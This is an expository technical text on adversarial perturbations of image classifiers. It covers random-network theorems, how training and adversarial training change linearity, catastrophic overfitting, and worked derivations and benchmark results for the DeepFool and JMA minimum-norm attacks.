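Mathematicians have proved that a gradient step reaches the boundary for networks with independent Gaussian weights. These networks have a single output $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class, so $\lvert f(x)\rvert$ is the margin.

We can estimate the distance to the decision boundary using a linear function $w\cdot x$. If $w$ has a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $w\cdot x$ typically has magnitude about $\lVert w\rVert\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, so the distance to the boundary is about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, which is the root-mean-square pixel value. For a 224 by 224 colour image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm, a root-mean-square change of about a third of a gray level per pixel. Relative to $\lVert x\rVert$, the distance shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

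*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that deep random networks have adversarial examples at about this distance if every layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to find them in random networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deep networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proved it for convolutional networks.

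| Random network | Main condition | What reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the last | following the gradient continuously or in small enough steps |
| One hidden layer, smooth activation | number of units less than exponential in $d$ | one gradient step |
| One hidden layer, ReLU | more than about $d\log^2 d$ units, but not exponentially many | one gradient step |
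| Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
| Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | number of channels does not grow too much between layers | one gradient step |

In the first result, Daniely and Schacham prove that the gradient stays long near the input, but not that the network is nearly linear. Within the necessary distance, only about $\log d$ of the strongly active units in each layer can turn off, and the rest keep the gradient's length above a constant. A path that follows the gradient must then lower the output steadily, but the path may curve, so a single straight step could miss.

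Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient is nearly constant near the input. They scale the input to have norm $\sqrt d$, so the expected distance to an adversarial example is about 1. With high probability, the output is then at most about 1, the gradient's norm is about 1, and for smooth activations the second derivative is at most about $1/\sqrt d$ in any direction, up to logarithmic factors. The second derivative is small because each unit's contribution has a random sign, so the contributions mostly cancel. Over a step of length 1, the gradient therefore changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is 0.26%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

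ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so for ReLU networks Bubeck and colleagues instead count the units that switch on or off during a step. A unit switches during a step of length $R$ with probability at most about $R\sqrt{2\log d/d}$, so a step of length 1 switches few units. The gradient can still jump over tiny distances, but they show that at most about $4d$ units switch in such a move, which changes the gradient by about $\sqrt{d/k}$ in a layer of $k$ units. This change is negligible only if there are many more units than inputs, which is why the table includes the extra condition.

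In a deep network, a switch in one layer also affects the layers after it. Bartlett and colleagues handle this by writing the change of gradient between two inputs as a sum over the $\ell$ hidden layers:

$$\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}A_j(x)\,\bigl(H_j(x)-H_j(y)\bigr)\,B_j(y).$$

Here $H_j$ is a diagonal matrix that records which units of layer $j$ are on, $B_j$ is the linear map from the input to layer $j$, and $A_j$ is the map from layer $j$ to the output. Each term contains the on/off states of one layer, and the proof bounds each term separately. The narrowest earlier layer matters most because it limits the number of dimensions in which nearby inputs can still differ when they reach layer $j$.

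This proof assumes impractically wide layers. The narrowest must have at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width, including the input, and $C$ is a constant. Even with one hidden layer and $C=1$, a 224 by 224 colour image would need about $10^{258}$ units. The theorem therefore describes a limit, and experiments are needed to show how large a network must be to come close to it. In Bubeck and colleagues' experiments with one hidden layer, a step along the gradient changed the output's sign in every case with more than 50 inputs and 50 units. Deeper networks needed more inputs and more units.

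Depth also matters in the theory, because the constants in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem get worse with each layer. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if depth grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can become almost constant and so have no adversarial examples.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position, which leaves less randomness. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition to split each convolution into small blocks and bound how much each block can stretch its input. Their proof sketch also shows how much error an attack can tolerate. Suppose the output is at most $a$, the gradient's norm is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Moving that far against the gradient lowers the output by at least $(2a/C)(2C/3)=4a/3$, which is enough to change its sign. The attack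 can tolerate this change in the gradient because its step is at least twice as long as the linear solution. An attack that has to find the smallest perturbation can't lengthen its step to compensate for the error.

A successful gradient step does not prove that the network is approximately linear. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) proved that a gradient step works at any width by working out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step, without showing approximate linearity.

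In random networks, the quick estimate $m/\lVert w\rVert_2$ is also close to the lower bound that uses the steepest gradient near the image. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied wide ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers and no biases. Up to constant factors, the steepest $\ell_2$ slope anywhere is $\sqrt{1+\ln L}$ times the slope at a typical input, or 2.2 times for 50 layers. The estimate therefore cannot be far above the true distance in such a network.

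### What training changes

These proofs rely on independent weights, whose contributions mostly cancel. Training adjusts all the weights to the same data, so their contributions may no longer cancel, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Networks might stay nearly linear if training hardly changed the weights. For networks with one hidden layer, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that the density of linear regions changes at most in proportion to how far the weights move.

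Szymkowiak and colleagues found that training can change the linear range a great deal. Along random directions, at a tolerance of 10%, the median departure scales before training were 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T, a fiftyfold difference between the smallest and largest. After training, all three were between 0.12 and 0.16.

The untrained ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-T fit the theory well because they stay close to linear far beyond the third of a gray level that a random linear function would need. ResNet-50 does not, possibly because of its depth. In untrained CIFAR-10 ResNets with 8 to 218 layers, the departure scale fell in inverse proportion to depth, but after training it was nearly the same at every depth. The theorems do not cover these architectures exactly, so the agreement is only rough.

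Most of the drop in departure scale happens early in training. Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a ConvNeXt-T through 128 passes over the ImageNet training set. Its median departure scale stayed above 13 gray levels for the first third of the first pass, fell to 1.4 by the end of that pass, and was 0.17 at the end of training.

The kinks in ReLU are probably not the main cause. ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-T use GELU, a smooth activation, and after training they depart from the linear approximation as early as ResNet-50, which uses ReLU. Growth in the number of linear regions is also unlikely to be the cause, because Hanin and Rolnick found that this number changed little during training, although their networks were much smaller. The remaining candidate is larger or better-aligned changes in the gradient as the perturbation moves away from the image.

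The linear range also depends on what the network learns. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. With shuffled labels, the median departure scale was 2.5 times as large as with correct labels when the network used ReLU, and 3.2 times as large when it used GELU. This is surprising because memorising random labels would seem to require a more irregular function. Fine-tuning trained ImageNet encoders on shuffled labels had a less consistent effect: the departure scale stayed at 0.15 for ResNet-50, doubled for ConvNeXt-T and rose fivefold for ViT-S/16. Nobody has yet fully explained what sets the linear range.

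Trained classifiers fail the linear test because their linear range has shrunk even more than the distance to their boundaries. On four ImageNet classifiers, DeepFool's first step had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, which is shorter than the distance to the boundary of a random linear function.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has already perturbed. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that whether this makes the network more linear depends on the norm. In ResNet-50 encoders trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.03 to 5, it shrank the gradient without extending the range over which the gradient is accurate. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels at every budget, about the same as without adversarial training. Over the same range of budgets, the squared movement that the Jacobian predicts for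 a random direction fell by a factor of about 1700, or about 41 in unsquared distance.

With $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the range did grow in most cases. For ResNet-50, the median rose from 0.23 gray levels to 0.46 at a budget of 1/255 and 0.38 at 4/255, but fell to 0.09 at 8/255. At 4/255, the median more than tripled for both ConvNeXt-T (0.13 to 0.42) and ViT-S/16 (0.23 to 0.77). All of these medians are below one gray level, while the budgets allow every pixel value to change by up to one to eight gray levels.

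The linear approximation can be worse for a robust network than for an ordinary one. Suppose that the linear solution is 0.1 gray levels long and the linear range is 0.2 gray levels. If robust training divides the gradient by ten and leaves the margin and the range unchanged, the linear solution becomes 1 gray level long, five times the range. The quick distance estimate rises tenfold, but it now relies on the linear approximation far outside the range where the approximation is accurate. In practice the margin may also shrink, which would offset some of the increase.

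For large perturbations, the linear prediction can be wrong by a large factor. At the largest $\ell_2$ budget, the median size ratio along random directions peaked at 658 for a perturbation of 37 gray levels, which means the embedding moved about 26 times as far as the Jacobian predicted.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on attacks with many steps is slow, so fast adversarial training uses a single fast gradient sign step at the full perturbation budget. The network can then look robust because it classifies the one-step examples correctly, while its accuracy collapses under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps within the same budget. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Bubeck and colleagues recount that the first networks trained against one-step attacks also later proved vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

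*SORA* (2026) points out that the loss can be low at the end of a one-step attack only if it curves strongly along the way. Without that curvature, the loss would keep rising along the gradient. Suppose the loss is $0.2+4t(1-t)$ at a fraction $t$ of the step. Its slope at the image is 4, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 4.2 after the full step, but the actual loss there is 0.2, the same as at the start. An attack that took only half the step would reach a loss of 1.2.

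This is a case of gradient masking, in which small adversarial perturbations exist but a misleading gradient keeps the attack from finding them. Testing several step sizes reveals it. In the example, the ratio of the real change to the predicted change is 0.9 at a tenth of the step, 0.5 at half the step and 0 at the full step. Testing only the full step would show that the prediction failed, but not that it is more accurate for shorter steps.

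Another way to detect the bend is to compare the gradient's direction at the image with its direction after the step. If the loss is linear, the cosine between the two gradients is 1. In the example, the slope along the step changes from 4 to −4, so the cosine along that line is −1. *SORA* uses a related measure, PertAlign, to estimate the local curvature. In training runs with several architectures and datasets, PertAlign and accuracy under PGD dropped at the same time. To avoid overshooting the peak of the loss, *SORA* shortens the training step where the curvature is high.

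*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead attributes the failure to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. The sign step moves every pixel by the same amount, whatever its gradient. The cosine between that step and the gradient $g$ is $\lVert g\rVert_1/(\sqrt d\,\lVert g\rVert_2)$, which is 1 if all pixel values matter equally but only 0.1 if the gradient is spread evenly over 1% of them. Moving the other 99% then has no first-order effect on the loss but can still change it through curvature. The paper proposes adapting the norm of the step to the concentration of the gradient, which takes only about 2% more compute than ordinary one-step training. With a noisy start and an extra consistency term, this method reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which is within half a percentage point of the best one-step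 methods.

The two explanations are compatible, since a concentrated gradient could allow curvature to dominate. But the evidence for both is largely that certain quantities change together during training and that certain remedies work, which does not show what starts the collapse.

### Penalties on curvature

A more direct approach is to penalise nonlinearity during training. Szymkowiak and colleagues describe two such methods from 2019. Qin and colleagues penalised the error of the linear prediction of the loss $\mathcal L$,

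$$\bigl\lvert \mathcal L(x+\delta)-\mathcal L(x)-\nabla \mathcal L(x)\cdot\delta\bigr\rvert ,$$

while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the curvature of the loss along the sign of its gradient. Both aimed to make networks more robust. If the error is at most $\gamma$ for every perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, Hölder's inequality limits the loss anywhere in that budget to $\mathcal L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla \mathcal L(x)\rVert_1+\gamma$. A network that satisfies this cannot hide a high loss behind a small gradient, as it can in catastrophic overfitting. The penalty only enforces the limit where training tests it, so a strong attack still has to confirm the result.

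The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that a form of regularisation that enlarged linear regions also improved robustness. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) take an adversarially trained network, replace some of its ReLU units with linear functions, and train it further. They choose units that could switch within the budget and that strongly affect the next layer. They aim to prove robustness, and the replacement tightens the verifier's bounds because a verifier has to approximate a unit that might switch but can handle a linear function exactly. *SORA* instead adapts the attack's step to the curvature.

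The success of such penalties would be consistent with the short departure scales that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, because the penalty limits the absolute error, whereas the departure scale depends on the relative error. Suppose that a loss rises by $10t+20t^2$ along some direction, and that training reduces this to $t+2t^2$. At $t=0.1$, the absolute error of the linear prediction falls from 0.2 to 0.02, but it is still 20% of the predicted change, so the departure scale is the same. In the $\ell_2$ results above, the gradient is likewise much smaller and the linear range is unchanged.

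The loss is also a different quantity from the margin or the embedding. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. If the margin is exactly linear and a step takes it from 5 to 0, the linear approximation predicts a final loss of 0.04, but the true loss is 0.69. If the margin starts at 1 instead, the prediction is 0.58, which is much closer. A network's loss can therefore become more linear just because the network becomes less confident, even if its decision boundaries keep the same shape.

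Szymkowiak and colleagues did not measure any encoder trained with either of the 2019 penalties, so it remains open whether these penalties lengthen the linear range of the margin.

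## Using the linear approximation in one step or in many

A somewhat inaccurate linear prediction can still guide an attack. The designer can linearise a quantity that stays closer to linear, recompute the gradient after every step, or keep the gradient's direction and find the right step length by testing different lengths on the network.

### Which quantity to linearise

An attack can linearise the margin between two scores, the difference between two probabilities, or the training loss. These can give very different step lengths. With two classes and a margin $m$, the softmax produces probabilities that differ by $\tanh(m/2)$. Suppose the margin is exactly linear with gradient $w$, so that the correct distance is $m/\lVert w\rVert_2$. Dividing the probability difference by the norm of its own gradient gives

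$$\frac{\tanh(m/2)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{sech}^2(m/2)\,\lVert w\rVert_2}=\frac{\sinh m}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

For a margin of 1, a single linear step computed from the softmax outputs is 18% too long. For a margin of 5, it is about 15 times the correct distance, because the softmax is nearly flat when the network is confident. The scores before the softmax don't have this problem.

With two classes, all three gradients lie along the same line, so only the length is wrong. With more classes, the loss can also give a worse direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_{j\ne c}p_jw_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of rival $j$ and $w_j$ is the gradient of its margin. This mixes the directions towards all the rivals, while the shortest path under the linear approximation leads to only one. If two rivals are equally close and equally probable, and their margin gradients are at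 right angles, the path to either boundary along the mixed direction is 41% longer than the shortest path.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, describe many known attacks in these terms. For example, the fast gradient sign method linearises the cross-entropy loss, and DeepFool linearises the margin. A flat loss has little effect on the sign method, which uses only the sign of each derivative and takes its step size from the budget. A minimum-norm attack also needs the right step length, so the margin is usually the better function to linearise.

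Some losses have zero gradient at the image. Balda and colleagues also attack networks that output numbers or images instead of a class, such as networks that colour black-and-white photographs. They try to maximise the squared error $\lVert f(x+\delta)-y\rVert_2^2$, where $y$ is the correct output. Its gradient at the image is $2J^{\top}(f(x)-y)$, which is zero if the output matches $y$. An attacker rarely knows the true colours, so they usually have to use the network's own output as $y$. The gradient is then zero, and the linear approximation predicts that no perturbation has any effect. But if an output changes at a rate of 10 along some direction, the squared error after moving a distance $t$ in that direction is $100t^2$, which reaches 1 at $t=0.1$.

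One remedy is to expand the loss around another point. Balda and colleagues pick a random perturbation $\tilde\delta$ within the budget and use

$$\mathcal L(x+\delta)\approx \mathcal L(x+\tilde\delta)+(\delta-\tilde\delta)\cdot\nabla \mathcal L(x+\tilde\delta).$$

In the example, the slope at $t=0.02$ is 4, which is enough to give the attack a direction. PGD does the same when it starts from a random point.

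The other remedy is to linearise the network but keep the square, which turns the squared error into $\lVert J\delta\rVert_2^2$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation follows the input direction to which the linearised network is most sensitive. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, it changes only the pixel value whose Jacobian column has the largest $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ version is NP-hard, so Balda and colleagues use a greedy approximation. The quadratic approach also needs the full Jacobian, which can be too large to store. For a network that reproduces colour images of 680 by 480 pixels, the Jacobian has nearly a trillion entries.

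Even the quadratic version misses perturbations in the null space of the Jacobian, where $J\delta=0$. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, note that such cases may require higher-order terms.

### DeepFool step by step

DeepFool linearises the margins again after each step. For the $\ell_2$ norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as follows.

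1. Start at the image, $x_0=x$, and record its class $c$.

2. At the current point $x_i$, compute the margin $m_j(x_i)$ of class $c$ over each rival $j$, and its gradient $w_j$ at that point.

3. Choose the rival $k$ with the smallest linear distance $m_j(x_i)/\lVert w_j\rVert_2$. It may differ from the rival chosen at the previous step.

4. Move to that rival's linearised boundary:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{m_k(x_i)}{\lVert w_k\rVert_2^2}\,w_k .$$

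5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the decision changes, then add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

For another norm $\ell_p$ with dual norm $\ell_q$, the distance in step 3 becomes $m_j/\lVert w_j\rVert_q$, and each pixel value moves by $-m_k\operatorname{sign}(w)\lvert w\rvert^{q-1}/\lVert w_k\rVert_q^q$, where $w$ is that value's entry in $w_k$. Balda and colleagues print the exponent of the norm in this formula as $q-1$ instead of $q$, which for $\ell_2$ gives a perturbation of length $m_k$ instead of $m_k/\lVert w_k\rVert_2$.

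With only two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero, applied to a function of many variables. The earlier margin of $1-10t+20t^2$, for example, reaches zero at $t=0.1382$. The first step goes to $t=0.1$, where the margin is 0.2 and the slope is −6 instead of −10. The second step therefore adds $0.2/6\approx0.033$ to $t$ and reduces the margin to 0.022. The third step reaches $t=0.1381$, with a margin of 0.0005. Each step is much shorter than the last, so the linear approximation has a smaller error.

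The example also shows why DeepFool needs the overshoot. Newton's method approaches the zero from one side here and never crosses it, so without the overshoot no number of steps would change the decision. Multiplying the third total by 1.02 gives 0.1409, which is past the boundary and 1.9% longer than necessary. An implementation should include the overshoot each time it tests the decision.

Most of the computation goes into the gradients. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, count about $2CK$ forward and backward passes through the network for $C$ classes and $K$ steps. With $K$ around 3, that is about 6000 passes for the 1000 classes of ImageNet, but only about 60 if the attack is limited to ten classes.

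Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. The method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, averaged 12%. That figure overstates how much taking only one step enlarges the perturbation, because the method is designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the comparison used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Measured in $\ell_\infty$, the method's perturbations were about three times as large as DeepFool's, instead of about five times.

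A crude attack can also mismeasure how training affects a network's robustness. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on fast gradient sign examples, the fast gradient sign attack overstated the change in robustness. It also did not detect a loss of robustness after the first pass through the training data, which DeepFool did detect.

### How DeepFool behaves on recent classifiers

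Szymkowiak and colleagues ran DeepFool on two versions of ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T and a ViT-S/16, all ImageNet classifiers. DeepFool's first step changed the label of fewer than 40% of images on every network, although it typically produced most of the predicted change in the margin.

The first step is more likely to change the label if it is no longer than the encoder's departure scale in that direction. Steps within this limit changed the label in 57% to 90% of cases. Longer steps, which made up 77% to 90% of the total, did so in 0.2% to 6.0% of cases for three of the networks and 25.5% for ConvNeXt-T. The separation was sharper in ResNet-50 encoders with $\ell_2$ adversarial training, where steps well below the departure scale almost always changed the label and steps above it almost never did.

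The number of iterations also tended to rise with the length of the first step relative to the departure scale.

| First step compared with departure scale | Median iterations |
|---|---|
| not longer | 1 |
| up to 3 times as long | 2 |
| more than 10 times as long | 3 or 4 |

DeepFool can therefore recover from a poor first prediction in a few more iterations. A designer who measures short departure scales should expect these extra iterations, but has no reason to stop using gradients.

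Szymkowiak and colleagues also found that the length of DeepFool's final perturbation was, in the median, within 0.6% of the shortest length that changes the label in the same direction. DeepFool's perturbations are therefore only slightly longer than necessary for the direction it settles on. The comparison varied only the length, so a shorter perturbation may exist in another direction.

A margin that depends on two coordinates shows the difference:

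$$m(a,b)=1-10a+20a^2-200b^2 .$$

DeepFool starts at the image, $a=b=0$. The gradient has no component along $b$ anywhere on the line $b=0$, so DeepFool never leaves that line. It ends near $a=0.138$, which is the shortest solution in that direction apart from the overshoot. But the nearest misclassified point is at about $(0.023,\,0.063)$, 0.067 from the image, so DeepFool's perturbation is about twice as long as necessary.

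The example is extreme, but it is consistent with what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say about DeepFool, which is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Brau and colleagues attribute the lack of a guarantee to the stopping rule. DeepFool stops as soon as the decision changes, which ensures that the perturbation works but not that it is minimal.

A random start can help. If DeepFool begins at $(0,\,0.01)$ in the example, the gradient has a component along $b$, and a single step reaches $(0.084,\,0.044)$, where the decision has changed. The distance from the original image is 0.095 instead of 0.138.

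### Moving many outputs at once

DeepFool targets one rival class per step, which suits a classifier that picks the class with the highest score. Some networks make decisions that depend on many outputs together. A multi-label classifier gives a separate yes or no for each of $n$ labels, such as "car" and "person", so it has $2^n$ possible answers. Other networks assign each class a codeword of $+1$s and $-1$s, and pick the class whose codeword has the largest inner product with the outputs. To force a particular answer from either kind of network, an attack may have to change many outputs by the right amounts.

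Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack (*JMA*) for this case. It finds the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that reaches a chosen answer under the linear approximation. The derivation leaves out the valid pixel range, and the attack clips the image afterwards.

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of $n$ scores, with Jacobian $J$, and suppose the attacker wants to move the scores by a vector $v$. The linear approximation requires $J\delta=v$. This has many solutions, because the image has far more pixel values than the network has scores. Any solution is the sum of a vector of the form $J^{\top}a$ and a vector in the null space of $J$. The null-space part is at right angles to the other and has no predicted effect on the scores, so it only adds length. Without it, the equation becomes $JJ^{\top}a=v$, which gives

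$$\delta=J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}v,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2=v^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}v .$$

The inverse of $JJ^{\top}$ exists if no score's gradient is a linear combination of the others. The square root of $v^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}v$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights each direction in score space by the size of the perturbation needed to move that way. If two scores have perpendicular gradients with norms 10 and 1, changing only the first score by one unit takes a perturbation of norm 0.1, while changing only the second by one unit takes a perturbation of norm 1. The nearest target in score space may therefore not be the one that needs the smallest perturbation.

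The next task is to choose $v$. Let $c_i$ be the codeword of class $i$. For an ordinary classifier, this is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The network picks the target $t$ if $(f(x)+v)\cdot c_t$ is at least as large as $(f(x)+v)\cdot c_i$ for every other class. These conditions are linear in $v$, and together they read $Av\le b$, where row $i$ of $A$ is $c_i-c_t$ and $b_i=f(x)\cdot(c_t-c_i)$. Tondi and colleagues minimise the Mahalanobis distance under these conditions. They use Wolfe duality, a standard way to replace constraints with multipliers, and obtain

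$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert J^{\top}A^{\top}\lambda\rVert_2^2+b\cdot\lambda,\qquad \delta^*=-J^{\top}A^{\top}\lambda^* .$$

This is a non-negative least squares problem, for which fast solvers exist. Row $i$ of $AJ$ is the gradient $g_i$ of class $i$'s lead over the target, so the perturbation is $-\sum_i\lambda_i g_i$. It is a non-negative combination of the directions that reduce each lead. With a single rival, it is the DeepFool step.

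For example, suppose two leads both have to fall by 1, and each has a gradient of norm 1, so reducing either alone would take a perturbation of norm 1. If the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, they point partly in the same direction. Both weights are 0.625, and the solution $(-1,-0.5)$ has norm 1.12. If the second gradient is instead $(-0.6,0.8)$, reducing one lead increases the other. Both weights are then 2.5, and the solution $(-1,-2)$ has norm 2.24. If the second gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$ but the second lead has to fall by only 0.5, the step for the first lead already reduces the second by 0.6, so the second weight is zero.

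In a multi-label classifier, every combination of labels is allowed, so it is enough to require the right sign for each score. This takes $n$ conditions for $n$ labels, whereas comparing the target with every other combination would take $2^n-1$, or about a million for 20 labels.

### When JMA's first step fails

If the network were linear, JMA would need only one step. For real networks, Tondi and colleagues add a fallback and a refinement.

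1. Compute $\delta^*$ at the current point, add it and clip the result.

2. If the network now gives the target answer, run a binary search back towards the point where this step began, and keep the smallest change that still works.

3. If it doesn't, return to that point and move only a short fixed distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of $\delta^*$. Then recompute the Jacobian and start again.

DeepFool keeps every full step, even one that fails, while JMA undoes a failed full step on the grounds that the direction is more reliable close to the point where it was computed. JMA's binary search shortens only the last step, so it can't remove a detour caused by earlier steps.

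Tondi and colleagues tested 200 images per task, with random targets. The table shows some of their results, with sizes given as root-mean-square changes in gray levels, calculated from the reported mean squared errors. The printed error formula lacks a square, but the values are consistent with a mean squared change. "C&W" is Carlini and Wagner's attack, in a multi-label version where the task needs it.

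| Task | Attack | Success | Size | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one class | JMA, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 81% | 3.2 | 51 | 7 |
| | JMA, $\epsilon=0.6$ | 98% | 5.3 | 16 | 2 |
| | C&W | 82% | 2.3 | 3578 | 1885 |
| CIFAR-10 with codewords | JMA, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 100% | 2.7 | 15 | 3 |
| | C&W | 99% | 3.2 | 593 | 340 |
| 20 labels, about 2 to change | JMA, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 100% | 0.4 | 30 | 26 |
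| | C&W | 100% | 0.6 | 181 | 470 |
| 20 labels, 10 to change | JMA, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 56% | 1.7 | 312 | 397 |
| | JMA, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 88% | 4.2 | 245 | 278 |
| | C&W | 58% | 1.5 | 582 | 1461 |
| | C&W, more iterations | 72% | 1.5 | 776 | 2184 |
| 20 labels, all to change | JMA, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 26% | 8.5 | 1484 | 1677 |
| | C&W | 0% | – | – | – |

Running time in seconds is a fairer comparison than iteration count, because the C&W count covers only the run with the final penalty weight. JMA takes much less time in every task where both attacks work. The perturbation sizes are averages over only the images where an attack succeeds, so an attack that also succeeds on harder images can look worse. Sizes are best compared at similar success rates.

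On the ordinary traffic-sign classifier, JMA's perturbations were about 40% larger than C&W's at almost the same success rate. Tondi and colleagues attribute this to JMA changing all the scores, while C&W concentrates on the target. That may not be the full explanation, because JMA's step is the shortest possible under the linear approximation. C&W probably also finds smaller perturbations because it makes thousands of small corrections on the real network. JMA is therefore a quick first attempt at measuring the minimum norm on such a classifier, not a replacement for a slower search.

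JMA is more useful when several labels have to change. On a different network, a Swin-B trained on the 80 labels of the MS-COCO photograph collection, it changed ten chosen labels in every test image with a perturbation of about 0.7 gray levels, while the multi-label C&W attack never succeeded. JMA's advantage in perturbation size is less clear on the 20-label task, where both attacks had success rates near 57% and needed similar perturbations to change ten labels.

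The iteration counts also show that one-step success depends heavily on the network and the task. Each successful JMA attack includes six binary-search steps, and any others are fallback steps. On CIFAR-10 with codewords and $\epsilon=0.5$, the average was 6.10 steps, or 0.10 fallback steps, so at least 90% of the successful attacks reached the target with their first full step. On the 20-label task with about two labels to change and $\epsilon=1$, the average was 6.42, so at least 58% did. The traffic-sign classifier needed about ten fallback steps on average, even with $\epsilon=0.6$.

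The choice of $\epsilon$ is a compromise between the number of iterations and the size of the perturbation. On a 2000-class ImageNet task, raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut the iterations from 27 to 12 but increased the perturbation from 0.5 to 1.7 gray levels. A very small $\epsilon$ can also make the attack fail, because it may stay in a region where the linear approximation is poor. In long runs, the Jacobian occasionally loses full rank, and JMA then finds no perturbation. Computation also grows with the number of classes, and the runs on the 2000-class task took between 160 and 446 seconds per image.

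### Linearising near the boundary

The linear distance becomes more accurate as the image gets closer to the boundary, and the bounds for a Lipschitz gradient show how quickly. In the earlier example with a margin of 1, the upper bound on the distance was 62% above the lower bound. With a margin of 0.1, the bounds are 0.0098 and 0.0102, which differ by 4%.

The direction improves as well. The shortest path from an image to a smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, and so does the margin's gradient at the nearest boundary point $p^*$, so the gradient there lies exactly along the path. $p^*$ is unknown in advance, but if the image is close to it, the gradient at the image is nearly the same.

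Brau and colleagues build their method on this fact. They compute the gradient once, at the image, and follow it in a straight line to the first point where the margin is zero. A root-finding algorithm locates that point by running the network, so only the direction of the step depends on the linear approximation, not its length. With several classes, one of their strategies solves a separate two-class problem for each rival class and keeps the smallest distance.

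They prove that the error of this distance is bounded within some radius $\sigma$ of the boundary. The radius depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives, which measure how flat the boundary is. Outside this radius, the method still gives a working perturbation if it finds a crossing, but the error bound is no longer guaranteed.

The guarantee is valuable because it compares the result with the true minimum, which DeepFool's stopping rule can't do. It also turns a measured distance into a lower bound on the size of every adversarial perturbation of that image. Brau and colleagues tested such bounds with strong attacks, which found no perturbation smaller than the bounds. But they estimate the radius $\sigma$ from experiments, so the bounds may be wrong if the estimate is, and failed attacks can't prove them right. Like the Lipschitz-gradient bounds, the theory doesn't apply directly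 to ReLU networks.

Many images are too far from the boundary for this guarantee. An attack can still benefit from the better gradient near the boundary by going there first. Suppose it has found a point $p$ on the boundary, where the margin's gradient is $g$. Linearising at $p$ and looking for the point closest to the original image gives

$$\delta=\frac{g\cdot(p-x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}\,g,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\lVert p-x\rVert_2\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert ,$$

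where $\theta$ is the angle between $p-x$ and $g$. If the cosine is 0.8, the linear approximation at $p$ predicts that a perturbation 20% shorter will reach the boundary. The network has to confirm it, because $x+\delta$ may be some distance from $p$. FAB, Croce and Hein's attack, uses a related step that also respects the pixel range.

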